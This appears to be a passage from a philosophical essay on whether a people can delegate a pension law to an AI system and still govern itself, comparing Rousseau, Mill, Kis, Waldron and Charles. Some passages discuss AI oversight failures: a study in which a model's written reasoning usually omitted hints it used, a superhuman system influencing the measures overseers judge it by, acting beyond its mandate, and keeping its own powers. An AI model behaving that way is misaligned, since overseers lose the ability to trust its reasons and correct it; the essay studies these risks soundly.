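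This argument offers only weak support for the pension law, because Kis justifies entrenching the principles that make citizens equals, and a retirement age is ordinarily a matter of policy. If equality is at stake, the builders may have the better claim. They can argue that a single pension age gives them far fewer years of retirement than it gives office workers, and that the founding majority ignored this because few builders belonged to it.

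### The vote-reversing machine

Kis uses a thought experiment to show that a delegate needs more than impartiality and good information, even if these seem to satisfy everything that equality requires. Citizens vote yes or no on a proposal by feeding ballots into a machine. At random times, the machine reverses the result by counting every yes as a no and every no as a yes. The machine favours no one, so the citizens remain perfectly equal, but they would still be right to feel insulted because it has disregarded what they meant by their votes.

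The machine violates the principle of positive responsiveness. A vote for a proposal may make no difference to the outcome, but it must never make the proposal less likely to pass. An AI system that weighed everyone's interests equally but ignored how they voted would be objectionable in much the same way.

Parliaments also break this principle, though indirectly. Suppose a citizen wants a policy and votes for the party that promises it. After the election, the party's members honestly change their minds and vote the policy down, while the other party would have adopted it under some conditions. Her vote then made the policy less likely. She could prevent this by giving her representatives binding orders, as Ulysses gave his crew, but they couldn't then use the better information that justified electing them.

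Kis therefore replaces orders given in advance with control afterwards. The citizens let their representatives judge for themselves, then correct them if necessary by removing them from office or overruling their decisions. Citizens control parliaments mainly through elections, which exert most of their influence before they are held. A majority that expects to face the voters in two years pays attention to protests, letters and opinion polls in the meantime.

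If a large and lasting coalition opposes a court's judgment, parliament can overrule it by amending the constitution. Kis thinks amendment should be difficult, but not so difficult that sustained popular opposition can never succeed. An ordinary majority can instead revise a law that the court has struck down, try to address the judges' concerns, and pass it again. This exchange may persuade some judges or legislators, or gradually build the coalition needed for an amendment.

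Removal would work differently on an AI system. Developers want their models to be indifferent to being replaced, and voters couldn't change an indifferent system's conduct by threatening to replace it. Its designers could instruct it to avoid whatever it predicts voters would punish, but it would then defer, as politicians do, to opinions it had good reason to think mistaken, which was the problem it was supposed to solve. Citizens who gave an AI system independent judgement would therefore have to rely mainly on overruling it.

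### Recognising the better procedure

Kis's argument depends on citizens being able to tell which procedure is likelier to be right. Waldron thinks this begs the question, because people who disagree about the right answers will also disagree about which procedure finds them. Telling them to choose the most reliable one therefore adds another dispute. Some believe people decide a question most responsibly when they have a stake in it, while others prefer judges with nothing to gain. Some trust scholars on questions of rights, while others think academic subtlety distorts clear thinking.

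Waldron argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that there is no reason to suppose courts protect rights better than democratic legislatures do. *Judges as moral reasoners* (Waldron, 2009) raises the possibility that the institutions judges work in prevent them from having any special skill with moral questions, even if they are good at moral reasoning as individuals. The same may be true of an AI system that reasons well about fairness in conversation but is used only to apply one statute to one set of accounts.

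David Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, argues that Waldron's scepticism also threatens majority rule. On Estlund's reading, Waldron seems to hold that power is legitimate only if its basis is beyond reasonable objection, that reasonable people disagree about everything, including what makes a procedure fair, and that majority decisions are legitimate. If the first two claims are true, the third is false, because someone can reasonably object to majority rule too. Estlund advises Waldron to accept that reasonable disagreement has limits.

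Estlund also doubts that fairness fully explains why people prefer voting. Tossing a coin between two policies is equally fair to everyone, yet nobody wants to make laws that way. Waldron suggests that majority rule gives people the greatest equal chance of deciding the outcome. In a group of 101, if the other hundred members are each equally likely to vote either way, a voter has about an 8 per cent chance of deciding a majority vote. She has a 1 per cent chance if the group draws one member's opinion from a hat, and no chance if it tosses a coin. Estlund replies that if only fairness matters, it is unclear why a bigger chance of deciding should count, since the coin gives nobody an advantage. Waldron's measure would also make a very small legislature the best kind, because each member's chance of deciding a vote rises as the group shrinks.

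So people probably do care whether a procedure tends to produce good decisions, but it is hard to find evidence that opponents can both accept. Kis thinks some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's view of the right answers. People who disagree about a verdict can agree that a judge who took a bribe, or slept through the testimony, was less likely to get it right. Kis uses this kind of evidence, about information and incentives, to argue for parliaments.

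Citizens could test a pension system in some of these ways. They could compare its life expectancy forecasts with how long people actually lived, or give it the same case in different words and see whether its answer changed. They could also remove occupation names from the records and check whether it still treated like cases alike. A supporter and an opponent of early retirement could agree on all these tests before seeing the results.

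But passing them would mainly show that the system was accurate and consistent. A system could forecast builders' life expectancy to within a month and consistently give everyone the same pension age, and the builders would still think it unfair. Kis's answer to Waldron therefore seems right about factual questions, where people can often agree on who knows best. Shared evidence is less help in deciding who should judge what the facts require, because it can rule out some bad judges without identifying the best one. This favours a narrow delegation in which the system estimates how long people will live and elected representatives decide how much a shorter life should count in setting the pension age.

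### The pension law in its three versions

If the law fixes a formula, the system is almost as mechanical as a rope, and Waldron's worry about independent judgement hardly arises. The drafter would still have to specify whether life expectancy means expectancy at birth or at 65, and which year's figures to use. Sweden's parliament changed the timing of pension reductions by redefining a single term. The objection from disagreement still applies in full. The builders object to the formula itself, not to how the system applies it, and a majority now agrees with them.

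If the law says "fairly", the system has to interpret the word, so the objection from independent judgement applies here too. The people's instruction permits a pension age of either 62 or 66 for builders, so it can't be what makes the system choose one of them, though defenders of the law might say that it gives the system its authority. Kis would allow the system this freedom if it were more likely than parliament to treat people as equals and the people could overrule it.

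With an open-ended delegation, the system chooses the policy itself. It might do very well on Kis's test of correctness, since it can easily read every health record and has no seat to lose. His test of control is much harder for it to pass. The pension law lets parliament overrule the system only by a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments, which resembles legislatures' control over constitutional courts.

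Kis accepts such weak control over courts because courts do so little. A court can't act until someone brings it a case. It reviews only a small share of the laws that others pass, and may strike one down only for violating the constitution. Elected officials also appoint the judges. An open-ended pension system would act on its own initiative, set terms for every worker in the country, and could base its decisions on any reason. It would do the work of a legislature with only as much supervision as a court gets. Waldron writes that when an elected body gets democracy wrong, citizens can take comfort that "at least they made their own mistake", but they could not say this about the pension system's mistakes.

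Letting a simple majority overrule the system would restore control but end the commitment. How hard it should be to undo the commitment is therefore a separate question from how well the system judges.

### Confining the delegate's judgement

Governments already hand decisions to experts they can't fully supervise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to manage this. He mainly discusses decisions about AI itself, such as how risky a model must be before a company has to test it thoroughly. But the problem he describes is general, because any expert agency may have its own aims and knows more than the legislators and judges who oversee it.

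When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. American courts apply this requirement leniently and have accepted "the public interest" as a principle, so "share the cost fairly" would probably pass. A pension law would need to be stricter than that to answer Waldron. The legislature could choose between equal years of retirement and equal years of work, and leave the system to calculate the ages. On very important questions, the Supreme Court also requires Congress to delegate explicitly. By the same rule, an instruction to keep pensions solvent would not authorise the system to abolish them for some occupation.

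Other limits concern how an agency decides. Courts often can't tell whether a technical decision is correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. Regulators had concluded that the belts would not work well because owners could detach them, but had not considered requiring airbags instead. A judge with no expertise in car safety could see that omission. Likewise, a judge wouldn't have to choose the right pension age herself to send a decision back if the system had raised the age for everyone without addressing evidence that builders become disabled earlier.

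The law also expects an agency to give its true reasons, not a justification it thought of afterwards. Caputo hopes that overseers will eventually learn more about a model, using tools that inspect its internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, than they can learn about human officials. These tools still need to improve. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints to the answers in test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A court reviewing the published reasons of such a system might not be reviewing its true reasons.

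American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before it takes effect. Caputo wants a similar duty for AI delegates, because the people affected often know things that experts don't. Builders could explain that many of them leave the trade at 58 with bad backs and never appear in the disability figures. An AI system could read and answer every comment, which no human agency can do when it receives a million. But lobbyists would learn which phrases tended to influence its decisions, so auditors would need to check whether it was responding to evidence or to wording.

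The public could take part earlier, by writing the principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that citizens draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that developers train every leading model in the country on it. The resulting principles would have a better claim to be the people's own than a company's document has. Abiri recognises that written principles make a system's general values easier to debate but do little to explain why it reached a particular decision. His plan includes special AI courts, so it too needs someone to interpret what the public wrote.

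From 1984, the US Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2024 it told them to decide the meaning for themselves. Under the newer rule, the pension system would do the calculations and judges would decide what "fairly" meant. That would keep a machine from making the final decision about what the law means, though Waldron would object to judges making it.

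New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 offers a model he might find easier to accept. Under the Act, courts can consider whether a statute is consistent with protected rights but cannot strike it down, and the attorney-general must warn parliament when a bill appears to conflict with those rights. A pension system could play a similar role by publishing the age it considered fair, with its reasons, whenever parliament proposed a different one. Members who went ahead would have to defend their choice to voters who had read the warning. In the twelfth year, the majority could answer the system's objections and lower the builders' pension age by an ordinary vote.

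## Can a people bind itself beyond recall and still govern itself?

The pension law binds the voters who passed it, but it can be repealed if two thirds of each of two successive parliaments agree. The voters could have made it impossible to repeal. Rousseau and John Stuart Mill both gave reasons to think that a free people cannot bind itself permanently, and some of those reasons also count against milder commitments.

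### Total and limited surrender

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau accepts that a people may want what some man wants today, but says it cannot resolve to want whatever he will want tomorrow, because it is "absurd for the will to bind itself for the future". He adds that a people that "promises simply to obey" dissolves itself, because once it has a master it is no longer sovereign.

His point about obedience applies only to a total surrender. A people that hands over the decision about its pension age still makes its own laws on everything else, so it hasn't dissolved itself. His point about the will is less convincing, though it applies to any commitment, however small. Someone who promises to repay a loan is undertaking to repay it whether or not she wants to, not predicting that she will want to, and there is nothing absurd about that.

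Rousseau's example of wanting whatever a man will want tomorrow fits some delegations better than others. It is much closer to accepting whatever pension age a system selects, since nobody has made that decision yet, than to adopting a formula. A people that adopts a formula knows what it is agreeing to, even if it can't foresee every result.

Rousseau accepted delegation that the people can take back. Rulers' commands can count as the people's will, he says, as long as the people are free to oppose them and stay silent. He describes government as a commission whose powers the people can "limit, modify or recover at pleasure". If repealing a law takes a two-thirds vote, silence does not show consent, because 60 per cent of voters may oppose the law and still be unable to repeal it. Rousseau did let a people give up control for a while if it was certain to get control back. He praised the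 Roman practice of appointing a dictator in an emergency, provided that the term was short and nobody could extend it. The dictator could suspend the laws but could not make new ones.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers a man who sells himself into slavery. We normally let people make their own bargains because we value their liberty. This man uses his liberty to give it up, so that reason no longer applies. Mill concludes that the law should not enforce the contract.

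Mill saw that his reasoning about slavery might apply much more widely, but he thought ordinary life constantly requires people to accept particular limits on their freedom. He doubted that any agreement should be wholly irrevocable, except perhaps agreements about money. He also held that someone who has encouraged others to build their plans on his conduct owes them something and can't simply change course. The pension law is about money, and workers have built their plans on it, so Mill's argument seems to allow the law and perhaps even to support it. But he was writing about people who had made a bargain themselves, unlike the voters who opposed the law.

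His argument does rule out permanently handing all lawmaking to an AI system. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This commitment is permanent, but it removes the people's power to stop governing themselves. A permanent pension age, by contrast, would remove one of the decisions that governing consists of.

### Why a commitment has to hold

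A good argument on the other side is that a commitment people can drop whenever they like achieves nothing. Without ropes, Ulysses could either stop his ears and miss the song or listen and die. The ropes gave him a third option, to hear the song and live, and in that sense they made him freer even though he couldn't move. If the crew had accepted his nods as a release, he would have lost that option just when he needed it.

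Ulysses needed the ropes to hold only until his ship was out of earshot of the Sirens. Staying tied up all the way to Ithaca would have gained him nothing more, so his case supports a commitment that lasts as long as the temptation does.

Some temptations may never pass. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. A delay would not help him, because he expects to be as conservative at sixty as at fifty.

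When he asks to be released, his wife can't easily tell what she should do. He may have become selfish, or he may have learned something about farming and peasants that he didn't know at twenty-five, and she can't decide which without taking a view on who should own the land. A founding majority that provides no way to undo its commitment settles the same question in advance, in its own favour, for everyone who will ever disagree with it. It also binds other people, whereas the young man was giving away only his own inheritance.

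### Three conditions for giving up a vote

Waldron's example of a people who vote for a dictator is a problem for anyone who thinks that fair procedures make decisions legitimate. If a majority vote is enough, the dictatorship seems legitimate, but if it isn't, a constitutional court set up by majority vote may be illegitimate too. *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review* (Charles, 2013), a master's thesis at Duke University, tries to defend the court without defending the dictatorship.

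Charles uses "delegation" narrowly, for cases where a majority gives another procedure the final say on some matter and a later simple majority can't take it back. American regulatory agencies don't count, since Congress can overrule them by ordinary law. He thinks delegation in this sense needs a special justification. Citizens who dislike a law have a reason to accept it if a fair majority vote produced it, but a majority that delegates removes this reason for every later decision on the matter.

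He sets three conditions. The matter must be one that something other than a majority vote can properly decide, the new procedure must be fair, and it must suit the matter. A coin toss is fair, for example, but it is no way to decide whether someone committed murder. Majority voting can be unsuitable too. If an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless one person leaves, a vote on who should go would depend on friendships and grudges, but the passengers could reasonably vote to draw lots.

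A constitutional court can pass this test because it decides only questions about constitutional rights, gives both sides an equal hearing, and ideally would reach the same result if they swapped places. Charles thinks such questions call for impartial judges who deliberate and publish principled reasons. An elected dictator fails on every count because he takes over all questions, including those that only a majority may decide, and settles them by his own will.

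Charles sets aside the Ulysses story and argues that citizens might want a court because they don't know who will be in the majority later, much as people buy insurance without expecting a fire.

When applied to AI, the conditions count heavily against the pension law. Charles suggests that majorities can delegate questions of individual rights but not questions of policy. One of his examples of an illegitimate delegation is a board of experts with the final say on all environmental issues. A pension age is ordinarily policy, so all three versions of the law would fail. But so would the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on treaties that every member state must agree to change. Many people would reject this test rather than give up the bank. Charles offers the line between rights and policy only as an illustration and doesn't defend it, so any judgment has to rest mostly on the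 other two conditions.

An AI system could do well on fairness, because auditors could test it for bias on thousands of cases, which nobody could do with a court. Whether it is suitable depends on what the law has it do. A system that only applies a formula raises few doubts. One that interprets a word like "fairly" would have to publish its true reasons, as a court should, and current models don't reliably do this. One that chooses its own policy would have power like a dictator's, though only over a single department.

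The conditions favour a different use of AI, which is to set constituency boundaries. Members of parliament are badly placed to vote on boundaries because their own seats depend on the result. A majority could instead give that decision to an independent system that follows a published standard.

Charles admits that judgements of suitability rest partly on intuition, and people who disagree about pensions will probably have different intuitions about who should set them. His test also considers each delegation separately, although a people might hand over one subject after another. Charles doubts that a series of legitimate steps could produce an illegitimate whole, because at least one step would probably be illegitimate itself. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes how it could happen. A legislature that sees an AI system perform well in one area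 has good reason to give it another, and in a crisis the system may act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards. Each step may look reasonable, but elected bodies end up with much less to decide.

### Choosing a way out

Charles's conditions also don't settle how a people should be able to end a delegation, except that a simple majority shouldn't be enough. The choice of rule matters a great deal, because some rules keep people from ending a delegation in a passing panic, while others keep them from ending it after a lasting change of mind.

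An example shows the difference. Suppose the pension country holds elections at the end of years 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, and members of parliament always follow public opinion at the time. When the law passes, 40 per cent of the public want to change it. In one version, a false rumour that the pension fund is empty raises this share to 75 per cent for the first six months of year 5, before it falls back to 40. In the other version, there is no rumour, but the share rises by two percentage points a year from the end of year 1 to the end of year 11 and then stays at 60, so the law's opponents become a majority just after the end of year 6.

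| Rule for changing the law | Six-month panic | Ten-year shift |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, at once | Law falls in year 5 | Law changes after year 6 |
| Simple majority twice, a year apart | Law survives | Law changes after year 7 |
| Simple majority in two successive parliaments | Law survives | Law changes after year 7 |
| Two thirds, once | Law falls in year 5 | Law never changes |
| Two thirds in two successive parliaments | Law survives | Law never changes |
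| No change until the law expires after 20 years | Law survives | Law lapses after year 20 |
| No release | Law survives | Law never changes |

These results support Waldron's claim that a delay is enough to deal with a panic. Asking the majority to vote again a year later stops the rumour from destroying the law, and it delays a lasting majority by only a year.

A single two-thirds vote gets both cases wrong. It passes the change made in panic, which has 75 per cent support, and blocks the one that 60 per cent still want after years to think. The cases differ in how long people have wanted the change, but the vote measures only how many want it. The rule also favours the existing law. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Under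 a two-thirds rule, 40 per cent who want to keep the law defeat 60 per cent who don't. That can be justified where a minority needs protection, but in the pension country the builders are the minority with the most to complain about.

Requiring two successive parliaments is particularly useful against governments that lose their nerve before elections. A government that wants to win votes by cancelling an increase can't do so until after the election. With a one-year delay instead, it could start the process early enough to cancel the increase before the election. But the two-parliament rule needs a minimum interval between the votes. If the rumour had begun three months before an election, both parliaments could have voted during the same panic.

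An expiry date protects a law from every kind of impulse, but only until the date arrives, so a rumour in the last month could end a law that had worked well for twenty years. An expiry date also depends on somebody enforcing it. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Rost recounts that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But in 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life. Shorter terms would give the builders an earlier chance, but a worker of 40 who will retire at 66 needs to know the rules for the next 26 years.

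None of these rules deals well with time inconsistency. A majority that wants to rescue workers who saved too little may be calm and may last for decades, so it looks the same as a majority that has learned something about manual work. A rule based on numbers of votes and months must therefore either stop both or let both through.

Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper ends with a more promising proposal, in which Congress would set the rules for economic policy but any new rule would take effect only after two years. Similarly, the pension country could let a majority lower the pension age only for people at least five years from retiring. The majority could then make policy for the future, but it couldn't rescue people who had saved too little and were about to stop work. This is a partial remedy, since parliament could still relent five years ahead. It would also be hard on a builder of 60,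 who would get nothing from a decision that helped a builder of 50.

Perhaps an AI system could judge whether a change of mind is serious by reading what millions of citizens say about it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, examine tools that summarise people's views from their own words. They argue that a public has no will apart from the procedures for finding it, so any summary is one reasonable picture among several. They would use these summaries to help a people understand itself, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions. The warning is especially relevant here, because a system that could refuse a release by judging the majority unserious would be deciding whether to keep its own powers.

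### Living under a far more capable power

Even a generous release rule may not satisfy philosophical republicans, who think that freedom means not being at anyone's mercy. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. Philosophers such as Philip Pettit call this condition domination, meaning that someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican view of freedom to AI and argues that being left alone is not enough to make people free.

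The objection still applies when a people chooses the power that will rule it, since the man in Mill's example also chose his master. And people might well choose an AI ruler. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

Rost considers a superintelligent system with about as many safeguards as a constitution could provide. It has a narrow mandate, human institutions can override or dissolve it, and they must reauthorise it regularly. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job. He still concludes that it would dominate people, because their formal right to override it is worth little if they cannot exercise that right in practice.

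He draws a comparison with central banks. Legislators know less about money than central bankers do, but with the help of economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's reasons and change its leaders. These checks operate separately, so if one is weak the others may still work. A system that understood policy far better than anyone overseeing it would weaken them all at once, because its overseers couldn't follow its reasons, judge its results or tell when to object. It might also be able to influence the measures they used to judge it.

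The pension country could run into a mild version of this without any superintelligence. After fifteen years, the ministry might have nobody left who could set a pension age, and a parliament that won its two-thirds votes would have no alternative ready. The ministry could prevent this by keeping a few actuaries to calculate the pension age themselves every year, which would also give parliament a figure to compare with the system's.

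One reply to the objection is that a formula can't dominate anyone, just as the ropes didn't dominate Ulysses. The reply works for the simplest version of the law, where only those able to rewrite the formula could dominate the country. It is weaker when the system has to interpret the word "fairly".

Another reply is that Rost's argument concerns a system that is better than people at most of the work of government, while a pension system may be better only at forecasting. Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. That would let it forecast life expectancy but not judge what builders deserve, so this reply is weakest where the system uses the most judgement.

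Every government also depends on the restraint of people who could overpower it. Charles remarks that the possibility of a coup isn't a decisive argument against having an army. But an army consists of citizens who can refuse an order. If a superintelligent system stayed within its limits only because it was corrigible, the people's control would depend on that disposition alone. Rost mentions using several systems to check one another. That might help, though people would still have to decide which to believe when the systems disagreed.

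Rost also discusses the objection that his result is circular, because he takes his standards from theories about human rulers and citizens with roughly similar minds, so a superhuman ruler seems bound to fail. He answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard of accountability, while an algorithm that advises American judges on sentencing partly fails the standard of legitimacy. This is a reasonable defence, but he concedes that nobody has worked out what it would mean for citizens to contest the decisions of a ruler so much more capable than they are. His argument therefore shows that republican theory as it stands can't justify such a ruler, but leaves open whether a revised theory could.

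Lechterman tests a different defence of democracy, that unequal political power creates social superiors and inferiors. He thinks this defence may not exclude an AI ruler, because an AI wouldn't live among people or enjoy privileges at their expense. Some philosophers reply that people would feel alienated from a world shaped by policies that weren't their own work, even good ones. Lechterman is unsure how much weight this deserves, since many people might accept some alienation in return for much less injustice. The alienation objection is weakest against a formula that the voters wrote themselves, and it gets stronger as the system makes more of the choices.

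### Which pension laws would count

These views differ less on whether to use an AI system than on what must accompany it. The table lists what each would probably require before the pension law counted as self-government.

| View | Fixed formula | "Share the cost fairly" | System chooses the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau | A simple majority can end it | The same | Unacceptable, because choosing the policy is making law |
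| Mill | No permanent loss of control | The same | The same, and only for limited subjects |
| Charles | A simple majority can end it, unless pensions are fit to delegate | Also a fair and suitable system, if no simple majority can end it | Unacceptable unless a simple majority can end it |
| Kis | Lasting opposition can change it | Also a system likelier than parliament to treat citizens as equals | Much closer control than two thirds of two parliaments |
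| Republicans | The people control who can rewrite it | People can check and contest its reading | Unacceptable if the system far surpasses its overseers |
| Defenders of firm binding | It holds as long as workers rely on it | The same | The same, though workers can't plan around an unknown policy |

The law as the voters passed it satisfies Mill, because it ends after twenty years. Every version of the law fails Rousseau's test, and Charles's too if pensions are a matter of policy. Kis's test, whether sustained opposition can eventually succeed, is harder to apply. In the invented case, the opponents are a majority for fourteen years before they get their way, and they win then only because the law expires. That seems a long time to wait for something that isn't a matter of anyone's basic rights.

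A law could meet most of these objections by using a fixed formula that parliament could change with two simple-majority votes, one before an election and one after it, at least a year apart. Changes would apply only to people five or more years from retirement. Rousseau would still object to the delay, and defenders of firm binding would say five years is too short to protect savings built up over a working life. But the law would survive the rumour, and governments couldn't cancel an increase just before an election. In the case of the ten-year shift, the majority would win its second vote soon after the election at the end of year 7. The first builders would retire early about five years later, instead of waiting for the law to expire after year 20.
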